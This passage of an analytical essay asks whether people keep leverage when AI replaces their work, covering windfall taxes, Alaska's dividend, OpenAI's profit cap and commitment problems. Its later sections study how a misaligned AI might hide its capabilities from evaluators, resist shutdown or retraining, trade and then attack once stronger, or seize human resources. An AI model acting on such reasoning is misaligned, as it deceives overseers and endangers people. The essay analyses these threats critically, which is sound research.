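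The boom has increased income tax revenue too. The government expects to collect 17% more in 2026, partly because of bonuses for chip workers. In 2025 SK hynix agreed with its union to pay 10% of its operating profit in bonuses. Oil workers have won good pay in the same way, because a few of them can cut off a lot of revenue by stopping work.

The political response has centered on how to share the companies' excess gains. President Lee Jae Myung has suggested a national debate on how to use them, and *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) describes a proposal for "social solidarity wages" to narrow the gap between large and small firms. Business groups and unions disagree about how much of the profits the state should take.

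The government also wants a "Future Fund" to save part of the windfall for years when revenue is lower. Jun (2026), in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*, reports that the fund could have as much as 212.3 trillion won. South Korea has good reason to save, because chip profits can vanish quickly. Samsung Electronics paid no corporate tax on its 2023 results after a slump that year.

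Like Ireland, South Korea still needs most of its people to work and pay tax. Neither government has responded to its windfall by neglecting the public, but both depend on the public's cooperation.

### Which conclusions carry over from oil to AI

The worry that AI revenue will make dictatorships last longer is fair where the ruler takes that revenue directly, as rulers of oil states have done with oil revenue since the 1970s. AI could strengthen the effect by reducing the ruler's need for soldiers and officials. The size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence from oil states may depend heavily on the Gulf states.

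Oil is a poor basis for predicting that established democracies will become dictatorships once AI companies pay most of the taxes. The evidence on oil-rich democracies is mixed, and AI companies that can move their profits may be more likely to influence a democratic government than to free it from outside pressure. Norway, Ireland and South Korea don't show that democracies will be safe either, since all three still rely on human work.

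A government won't necessarily let people become poor as soon as it stops needing their work. Qatar's citizens live well, and a government rich from AI might find it even cheaper to provide for everyone. But Qatar's rulers still need some of their citizens' support, and they can keep that support without giving citizens control of the government.

Evidence from oil states is least useful for predicting what would happen in a fully automated economy. People under an oil ruler can usually still do work that somebody, at home or abroad, would pay for. If AI could do nearly all of that work more cheaply, they would lose this fallback as well as their leverage over the ruler. No oil state has been in that position, so the case for expecting this outcome rests on economic models and arguments about incentives.

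## Plans to share the wealth AI creates

If AI did nearly all the work, people could still live well on a share of what it produced. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's proposal to tax capital instead of labour and give citizens both money and ownership. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who thinks a large basic income could be a small part of the answer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes letting AI agents run a new kind of corporation. To address the worry that these corporations would grow rich, it suggests that people could tax them and share the money.

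The argument behind such plans has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will produce enough for everyone to live well without working.
2. Taxes, a public fund, a company's promise or people's own shares will bring them part of this income.
3. The payments will continue after people have nothing left to withhold.
4. So people will be safe without work.

Intelligence abundance makes premise 1 likely, and most of the detailed plans are about premise 2. The replacement test bears on premise 3.

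### A basic income from taxes on AI

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Korinek and Lockwood's taxes on consumption and, later, on AI capital could pay for one. They calculate that a US consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% just to replace all existing taxes.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt, as would small AI companies. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without an AI industry could collect it too.

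An AI company could underreport its tokens, so the cloud provider that runs its models would check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for the type of model, and as a last resort it could inspect how the model works. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably. A firm that ran a free model on its own computers could also avoid the tax.

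The tax would raise little today. Consumers provide less than half of OpenAI's $40 billion in annual revenue, so a 10% tax on what they pay would bring in under $2 billion. That is less than $6 for each person in the United States, even if all of OpenAI's customers lived there.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect a token tax to matter less as AI improves. In their model, AI software can run on any available hardware, so chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive nearly all income. Only revenue from taxing that hardware, or from owning a share of it, would grow as fast as the economy. In practice, the price of a token also covers the hardware it runs on, so a token tax might stay important for longer than their model suggests.

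A basic income depends on AI companies continuing to pay the government and on the government continuing to pay everyone else. Companies will pay as long as the government can punish them for refusing. Politicians' need for votes and the state's need for workers both give the government a reason to pass the money on, but under the replacement test the state no longer needs workers.

A basic income could also shrink as a share of national income without being abolished. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners would lobby for it to grow more slowly than their own incomes. If it started at 20% of national income and rose by 2% a year while the economy grew by 10%, its share would fall to 4.4% after 20 years.

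Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But they suggest collecting it only once AI has transformed economic growth, so that the tax does not hold back innovation. If a government passed the law in 2027 and began collecting in 2040, it would have 13 years to repeal the law, and it might have less reason to keep it each year.

Growiec and colleagues also describe "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, governments would limit how many robots and AI chips companies could build, sell permits for them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this harder to evade than a profit tax, because they would have to buy the permits before building. But governments would still have to choose to pay the dividend.

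### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid its residents from a public fund since 1982. Voters amended the constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals would go into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and two years later it sent each resident a dividend of $1,000, worth more than $3,000 in today's money.

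The dividend was so popular that politicians hesitated to cut it. In 1999, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But after another fall in oil prices, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The state supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the annual budget and the governor's veto, even though state law included a formula for it.

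Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has continued to set the amount each year. In 2026 it chose $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, and nearly 600,000 people were due to receive the payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

These payments come to about $720 million. The fund sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue the legislature could spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Most of this money therefore pays for government. Residents benefit from that too, but Keithley argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (2026) that cutting the dividend makes life harder for poorer and middle-income families.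 A $1,000 cut is 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

Alaska gives some support to premise 3. The state has no income tax or general sales tax, yet it has paid a dividend for more than 40 years to people who did nothing to produce the oil. But the state still needs those people to work and vote. Even so, the dividend buys much less than it did in 1982.

A fund that replaced wages would have to be much larger than the Alaska Permanent Fund, which holds $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 per resident. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would need $400,000 per person to give everyone $20,000 a year.

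An AI fund could get its assets from companies. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, suggest that firms receiving major public research grants, computing or contracts hand over 1–5% of their equity. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares to a fund that would pay every American adult.

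Korinek and Lockwood favor early government ownership because it works as insurance. The shares would pay little if AI disappointed and a great deal if it replaced most workers. A government that already held them would also have less need to seize wealth later, and a seizure might make investors fear another one.

### Promises by AI companies

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that are enormous relative to world output. In one illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so a company with profits of $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion, or $45 for each person on Earth.

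A company might sign because the promise costs almost nothing today and could earn it goodwill from staff, customers and governments. By the time payment was due, it might no longer need that goodwill, and it would have a strong incentive to move its profits to a firm that had never signed. It would also be earning more than all but a few governments collect in tax.

OpenAI made a promise of this kind and later withdrew it. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which existed to benefit humanity.

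OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the share price rose enough. Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

The nonprofit probably gained if OpenAI turns out to be moderately successful, since under the old rules investors would have taken most of the profits until they reached their caps. It gave up much more if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich, which is also when other people would be most likely to need the money. Suppose the company had $10 trillion to distribute and the caps limited investors to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but a 26% stake would bring it $2.6 trillion.

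Investors had leverage over OpenAI's decision to restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have cut a planned $40 billion investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court, and won some concessions on safety and the nonprofit's control. The people meant to benefit from the excess profits had no investment to withhold and no vote on the change.

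### Why people may not believe a promise to share later

People can demand a share of AI's gains while companies and governments still need them, but most of the payments would come due after that need ends. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the side making the promise will later have a reason to break it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century European elites faced a similar problem and gave poorer men the vote because a promise of money would not have been believable.

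In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can revolt only in some years, perhaps when a slump or a lost war has weakened the government. The elite can offer money when revolt is possible, but the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes.

Suppose poor people each earn 10 a year, a payment from the elite would add 6, and a successful revolution would raise their income to 13. They value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's. If they could count on the payment every year, they would have 16 a year and no reason to revolt. But the elite will pay only in years when the poor could revolt. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, an offer made during a crisis is worth the same as a steady income of about 10.9, so the poor revolt. If it is possible in eight years out of ten, the offer is worth about 14.9, and they accept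 it.

A frequent threat therefore makes a promise easier to believe. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, created a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Voting rights let the majority set taxes after the danger of revolt has passed. When Earl Grey introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, he said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s the House of Commons largely opposed further reform because it saw no need for it. After an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, the 1867 Reform Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

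Acemoglu and Robinson accept that competition between parties, pressure from the middle class and new ideas about equality also helped to spread the vote. Having the vote also does not guarantee people a generous share of wealth. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality after taxes.

The commitment problem would be worse with AI. In the nineteenth century, an elite that broke its promise to share wealth still had to worry about the next crisis. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes a model in which the elite shares just enough to prevent a revolt. If machines could defeat any revolt, the elite would share nothing.

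Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They know that coups happen, but they think people who have already formed political parties are hard to exclude. France shows that people could lose the vote even when the state needed them. All French men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, but 2.8 million lost it under new restrictions in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

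### Living on capital

Private ownership might avoid the commitment problem, because shareholders do not need a government to vote them an income every year. Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a version of this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but expects them to keep owning capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earned money, people could tax it.

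Davidson does not think this would protect everyone. He expects wealth to become highly concentrated, and his main disagreement is with the claim that all of humanity would lose its economic power.

Jan Kulveit replied that property and taxation depend on the state, which enforces ownership and collects taxes, so people who lived on capital or transfers would rely more heavily on the state. He added that officials might collect income in people's names without giving them much say over it, as Britain's tax authority does for the king. Another commenter objected that it took rebellions and the execution of Charles I for British kings to lose their power.

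Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. For example, if thieves take all the savings of a worker who has $50,000 and earns $60,000 a year, the worker loses the equivalent of ten months' pay, but a retired person who lives on the $50,000 a year that $1 million brings in would lose their whole income if the $1 million were stolen.

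Duvenaud's reply is convincing. Wages give people money and also protect them against broken promises, and a dividend of the same size would not replace that protection.

Most people also own too little for Davidson's argument to apply to them. Growiec and colleagues cite a figure above 0.9 for inequality in US share ownership, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. According to Keithley, the middle fifth of US households averaged about $1,300 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income in 2024, compared with $10,200 for the top fifth. Even if AI made these returns ten times as large, households in the middle fifth would average only about $13,000 a year from them.

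Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, but its private investors have already gained from its early growth.

Davidson suggests spreading ownership through a one-time tax on AI. The government would use the money to give everyone some capital, which they would have to invest, and they could spend only the returns. People would then have an income without the government having to redistribute money every year.

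### What could make a promise last

Broad ownership makes people less reliant on being economically needed, because income from their own property is harder to take away than a government payment. Alaska's legislature can now reduce the Permanent Fund dividend by passing a budget. If Alaskans owned the fund's shares in their own names, the legislature would have to take their property to reduce their income. Ordinary shareholders also have powerful allies, because a company normally has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, including those owned by billionaires.

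People can lose this protection by selling their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. Growiec and colleagues therefore think people should not be able to transfer publicly granted capital. But a special class of shares for the public would be easier to cut off, because nobody powerful would own any. It might be safer to give people ordinary shares in accounts from which they can withdraw only the income.

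A government can still confiscate what people own. In 2008 Argentina moved private pension savings worth about $30 billion into the state system, even though it needed the savers' work and votes. It said it was protecting them from the financial crisis.

Constitutional rules make a promise harder to break, but only if they cover what was promised. Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal but not the dividend or the principal's purchasing power. The fund earned $8.2 billion in its latest financial year and, for the second year running, moved none of its earnings into the principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). At 3% inflation, every $100 of principal loses about $6 in value over two years. A better rule could fix these gaps, but it would work only if officials obeyed the courts. A ruler who no longer needed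 people's cooperation and controlled the machines that enforce the law could still break the promise, so the rule would only have delayed the problem.

Adopting a plan early also postpones the problem if people receive only a promise, because a government can repeal the law before payments begin. Like the dockworkers, people would do well to bargain while they are still hard to replace, but they should ask for shares now instead of payments later.

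Dividing control could lower the reliance further. Suppose a government needed the consent of trustees elected by the recipients to reduce the payments, and custodians in several countries held the shares. A leader who wanted to stop the payments would have to overcome several bodies, including one with a direct interest in continuing them. The recipients had no such representative when OpenAI removed its profit cap. This arrangement would also have to divide control over the AI systems used by the police and the army, or the leader could force the trustees to agree.

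The argument that people will be safe because AI's gains will be shared is therefore weaker, and how much weaker depends on premise 3. The argument fails for a basic income or a company promise that the payer can cancel without losing much. It holds up better if people already own the assets and taking them would require the agreement of others who would lose by it.

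## The claim that AI systems will need people

The arguments so far have mostly concerned people who own or command AI. A misaligned AI would pursue its own aims and have no loyalty to any of them. Some writers still expect such systems to spare people, because the systems would need human workers to keep them running or would gain more from trade than from war.

### Whether a takeover would defeat itself

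The simplest version of this hope has three premises:

1. AI systems run on chips, electricity and repairs that people provide.
2. A takeover would cut off that supply.
3. An AI with aims of its own would foresee this and want to keep running.
4. So it would not attempt a takeover.

Premise 1 is true today, but it would become false if AIs became self-sufficient. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first, robots would have to maintain the power grid and data centers. The AIs could make room for more copies by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations.

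An AI could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient. If people still maintained the power stations by hand and then stopped, the electricity might fail before the AI had enough robots in place to take over. In an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to end this dependence on people quickly, since automating their own production would make it faster and cheaper. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years.

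The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AI systems will need people for much longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives less than a 10% chance that they will stop needing people within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He argues that robot hands are still clumsy and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Six years before the interview, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

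Lee also points out that much of what chip workers know is not written down. If everyone in the industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is a costly bottleneck, and that future systems should be good at working things out by trial and error.

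Lee's delivery robots are better evidence about low-profit jobs than about chip factories, where the rewards for automation are much larger. His point about unwritten knowledge is harder to dismiss. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence suggests how to track the change. Cotra asks how much a sector's output would fall if people withdrew, or their "withdrawal loss". In farming the loss is still 100%, because tractors need people to operate them. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all by themselves, and "parity" when losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if people left. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and expects chip and power production to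 reach it later.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because an AI can take over without killing its workforce. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and ruled them by force. Cotra thinks an AI could control the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could in principle direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

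The number of workers an AI would need matters. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to control much of the economy. One that needed only a few thousand could threaten them or find volunteers. Its dependence would protect those workers' lives, but not their freedom or anyone else's life.

An AI that understood premise 3 could also wait until it no longer needed people, and hide how close it was to that point. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI whose evaluators would halt it if they knew how capable it was. In the model, a highly capable AI does better by appearing weak, whether or not it is misaligned, unless the evaluators are likely to catch it pretending. People might therefore not notice when they lost the protection of being needed.

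The argument gives a temporary reason to doubt that an AI would exterminate people. It isn't a lasting check because premise 1 eventually fails, and premise 2 fails even sooner if the AI can make people work for it.

### Whether trade would always pay

The second argument relies on comparative advantage, so it does not require people to be better than AI at anything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its trading partner does. Economists have used this idea for two centuries to explain why a rich country gains by trading with a poor one that is less productive in every industry.

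Suppose an AI can complete either 100 chip designs or 10 repairs in an hour of computing. A person can complete either one design or two repairs in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each repair. The person gives up only half a design, and so has the comparative advantage in repairs.

Suppose the AI has 100 hours of computing and needs 200 repairs. Working alone, it spends 20 hours on repairs and produces 8,000 designs in the other 80. If people do the repairs instead, which takes them 100 hours, the AI can produce 10,000 designs. It might give them four designs per repair, or 800 in all, and keep 9,200. The people could have made only 100 designs in those hours, so both sides gain.

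Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used this reasoning to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. His argument requires some limit on the amount of AI, such as a shortage of chips. A reply on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, explains that cheaper computing does not by itself remove the advantage, which depends on the other work the same computing could do. When Smith reposted the essay there two years later, he stressed that he had called continued well-paid work possible, not certain.

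Smith was writing about jobs. To turn his point into a reason why a misaligned AI would spare people, we need a longer argument:

1. People will always have a comparative advantage in something.
2. An AI will therefore always gain more by trading with them than by ignoring them.
3. It will also gain more by trading with them than by taking what they have.
4. So it will leave them alive and pay them enough to live on.

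Premise 3 does not follow from the theorem, because the theorem compares trade with no trade and assumes that neither side can rob the other. People need land, energy and materials that an AI could use to run more computers. The table extends the example to a case where the AI seizes the resources the repair workers live on.

| What the AI does | Hours of computing | Designs it keeps |
|---|---|---|
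| Ignores people | 100 | 8,000 |
| Trades with people | 100 | 9,200 |
| Seizes resources worth 5 hours | 105 | 8,500 |
| Seizes resources worth 30 hours | 130 | 11,000 |

The workers save the AI 20 hours of repairs, or 12 after subtracting their pay. Trading with them is therefore better for the AI than seizing their resources only if those resources would give it fewer than 12 extra hours. Cutting their pay would not help much, because if the resources are worth more than 20 hours, the AI would do better without the workers even if they worked for nothing. The AI would also lose something by fighting for the resources, but a strong enough AI might lose little.

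The AI may not need to break any law. If it can earn 3,000 designs from the land the workers rent, it can outbid people who earn 800. Mohseni reports that Smith recognised this danger. If energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. The limit on chips that protects people in Smith's argument is unlikely to be permanent, because an AI short of chips has a strong reason to build more factories and power stations.

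Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied to hopes of this kind in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argues that an AI able to use all the Sun's light would not leave Earth its share, even though that share is less than a billionth of the total. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, about the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it but would still say no. He would also refuse to buy a biscuit for $77, because he can get one elsewhere for less. Yudkowsky adds that the law of comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived.

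Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that a peaceful market could do similar harm. AI could increase the supply of labour much faster than the supply of other inputs, especially land. If output is proportional to √(labour × land) and AI makes labour a hundred times more plentiful, each worker adds a tenth as much to output as before. Someone who used to earn five times what they needed to survive would then earn half of what they need. Better technology would push wages back up, but it would have to double output for this person to earn enough to survive.

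Restrepo's more reassuring result on wages holds if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, but Barnett's argument treats land as scarce too. In the example, people would keep their comparative advantage however far their wages fell, and an employer would still gain by hiring them at a wage too low to live on. Landowners would gain because output and rents would rise tenfold.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's essay, objects that the theorem relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the conditions it was designed for. The theorem still holds, because there may always be some price at which hiring a person is better than ignoring them, but the safety argument fails at premise 3. Trade can protect people for a while if AI is short of chips, if it has little use for the land and energy people depend on, or if seizing them is risky.

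### Whether legal rights would make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from a game in which people and an AI can attack each other, rather than assuming that neither will rob the other. They ask what legal change would make both sides prefer peace. People attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals, and the AI attacks by permanently disabling or destroying humanity. The game's payoffs represent how much each side values each outcome.

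| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and AI systems would both prefer peace to war, but each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates this prisoner's dilemma by treating an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI has good reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it if it already expected to be deleted.

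Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem, because it benefits the AI at people's expense and people could later withdraw it. A treaty not to fight would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it.

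Each such trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then the best outcome for both, although an AI that expected people to attack would still do better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

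They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies could keep gaining from each other, which may not be true of people and AI.

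Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. If people had nothing to offer, they write, "Private law rights will generate no human safety", and an AI would again do best by seizing people's resources. Trade in land or materials could keep the peace only until the AI had bought what it wanted. Their hope for a longer peace rests on comparative advantage, which depends on what AI is short of. An AI short of chips might pay people well to maintain its servers, because people do not need AI chips to live, but an AI short of energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

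The argument has other weaknesses even while people have something to sell. The total of 5,001 gives a trade years from now the same weight as one today. If each side values the next round a little less than the current one, trading forever is worth 3 divided by the discount per round. That exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06%. This limit allows a discount of about 20% a year with daily trades, but only 0.7% a year with monthly trades. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more rounds are needed. That is true below the limit, but above it no number of rounds is enough. If human work became worth a tenth as much to the AI, the limit would be a tenth as high.

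The model also works only if there is no last round that both sides know about, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose everyone knew that human work would be worthless after a certain date. On the final day, one more trade would be worth 3 and an attack up to 5,000, so each side would attack. Each side would expect this and do better to attack a day earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the present. Uncertainty about the date helps prevent conflict, so better forecasts of when AI will stop needing people could make conflict more likely.

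An even more important assumption in Salib and Goldstein's model is that a late attacker gives up everything it earned from earlier trades. The appendix has a shorter version in which each trade is worth 4 to each side and a successful attack is worth 10. After two trades, each side has 8. A third trade would bring that to 12, whereas an attack would leave the attacker with 10. If the attacker could keep its 8, it would end up with 18, and peace would collapse. A war might destroy that wealth, but they themselves describe the winner as taking whatever survives.

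An AI could therefore do best by trading for years and attacking once it had grown stronger. If people expected this, they would have a reason to shut it down first, which is the conflict the rights were supposed to prevent. Mohseni finds that a binding promise would solve the problem, but the promise would have to bind an AI that might by then be able to outwit whoever enforced it.

Salib and Goldstein answer that the law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without oversight, or to get better at the tasks people still do best. People could also make war more damaging, for instance with an emergency system that would cripple production of advanced chips. AIs would lose far more from this than people would. In *How to Count AIs*, written with Yonathan Arbel, they propose AI-run corporations that would own the computing power the AIs need, so that a court could punish an AI by taking some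 of it away. All these measures work only if a stronger AI cannot defy the people or courts that enforce them.

Mohseni's model gives a condition for how long such measures can work. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

share of resources people need < (1 − θ) + γ

where θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people, and γ is the fraction people could make it lose in a conflict. If it could produce 97% alone and people could cost it another 2%, it would leave them at most 5% of all resources. That might be plenty if technology had made food and housing cheap, but not if people needed 10%. When the AI no longer needs people at all, only γ protects them, and γ shrinks as the AI's output grows unless people can do more damage too.

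Mohseni accepts one objection, which he attributes to another essay by Barnett. An AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to harm them, especially if its goals are limited and satisfying people takes few resources. In that case, the AI's limited goals would keep people safe, whether or not there were contracts.

The proposal could reduce the danger from AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but still gain from working with them. It stops working once human work is worth too little. The losses from war would not deter an attack by themselves, since the first game already includes them and attacking is still the better choice. People would have to make those losses much larger than the game assumes, and keep them that large.

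### A legal order that AIs also rely on

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason to expect AIs to respect people's property. According to Mohseni, Hanson argued in 2009 that what matters most is a law that all parties accept, and that people could then live on income from what they own. They would be like today's pensioners, whom younger people could easily rob but mostly don't, partly because they rely on the same courts and banks. The argument can be set out like this:

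1. AIs will have different aims and will need law to protect them from one another.
2. The law they use will also protect what people own.
3. Robbing people would weaken that protection for the AIs themselves.
4. So they will respect people's property even if they have no use for human work.

*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a similar reason for AIs to honour a "synthetic social contract" that gives them legal ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they run on. The contract would protect them from each other as well as from people.

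Premise 1 could be false if one AI came to dominate. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker, and they would then need no property law among themselves. Many separate AIs with conflicting aims would be safer for people in this respect, although they might also fight.

History gives more reason to doubt premise 3. From 1887 the United States divided much of the land that Native American tribes held in common into individual plots, and opened much of the rest to settlers. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could break its treaties with the tribes. Settlers went on buying land and enforcing contracts in the same courts, because the government clearly distinguished their property from Native Americans'. AIs could distinguish just as clearly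 between themselves and people.

AI systems might hesitate to rob people if they feared being robbed next. An older AI that newer ones could overpower would be in much the same position as people, and would have reason to oppose any rule that let the strong rob the weak. This would protect people only if the vulnerable AIs were together powerful enough to defend the law, and if they did not trust a promise that only people would be robbed.

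Something also has to enforce the law after people lose their leverage. Mohseni points out that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, whose concern for people would then matter, or a constraint inside each AI, which is a form of alignment.

Hanson's argument passes the replacement test because none of its premises requires human labour to be worth anything. The law could protect people for as long as AIs relied on it and could not easily rewrite it to exclude humans, so it might be a lasting check. But premise 3 is far from certain, and the law would protect only what people already owned, which for most of them is very little.

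## Influence that does not come from being needed

Hanson's comparison with pensioners also casts doubt on the claim that people lose influence once nobody needs their work. Most retired people cost the government more in pensions and health care than they pay in tax, and they can't strike because they have no jobs. Yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to upset them.

In July 2024, a British government that had just won a huge majority announced that about 10 million pensioners would lose a winter heating payment of £200 to £300. Less than a year later, after heavy losses in local elections, it restored the payment to most of them.

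### How pensioners get their way

Older people are powerful largely because they vote. The US Census Bureau found that 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (Vlandas, 2023) adds that older Europeans are more likely to belong to a political party and that older Americans donate more to campaigns. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, pensioners have kept explicit control after losing much of the implicit control that comes from being needed.

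Vlandas argues that being outside the labour market changes what older people want from a government. Inflation erodes their savings, but unemployment rarely affects them, and few have children at school. He cites studies finding that older people are more opposed to pension cuts and, across 12 OECD countries, less supportive of education spending. In most of those countries, opinion on education spending differs more by age than by income. Governments with older electorates tend to spend more on pensions and less on education and families. In Britain, nearly 70% of people over 70 voted Conservative in 2019, and Vlandas notes that pensions stayed protected while the economy did badly.

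This is awkward for Drago and Laine, who think governments build schools because educated people pay more tax. An ageing country has fewer workers to support everyone else, so on their account it should try harder to make each one productive. Instead, more of the money goes to retired people. Pension spending rises partly automatically, because more people reach retirement age each year. But governments that want to save money often raise the retirement age for current workers and spare people who have already retired.

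### Whether pensioners are a fair test

One reply is that pensioners earned their pensions by working, so we can learn little from their treatment about people who never work. American benefits partly support this. In 2026 the average retired worker received about $2,071 a month from Social Security, which depends on past earnings. Disabled people who have never been able to work often rely on a different federal payment of at most $994 a month, which they can lose if they have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that has not changed since 1989. These disabled people have the same right to vote as pensioners but are far fewer, which may explain some of the difference.

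Pensioners also have allies who work. If a government slashed pensions, many workers would have to support their parents, and all workers could expect smaller pensions themselves, so they have reason to vote to protect them. In a fully automated economy, nobody would have working relatives to take their side.

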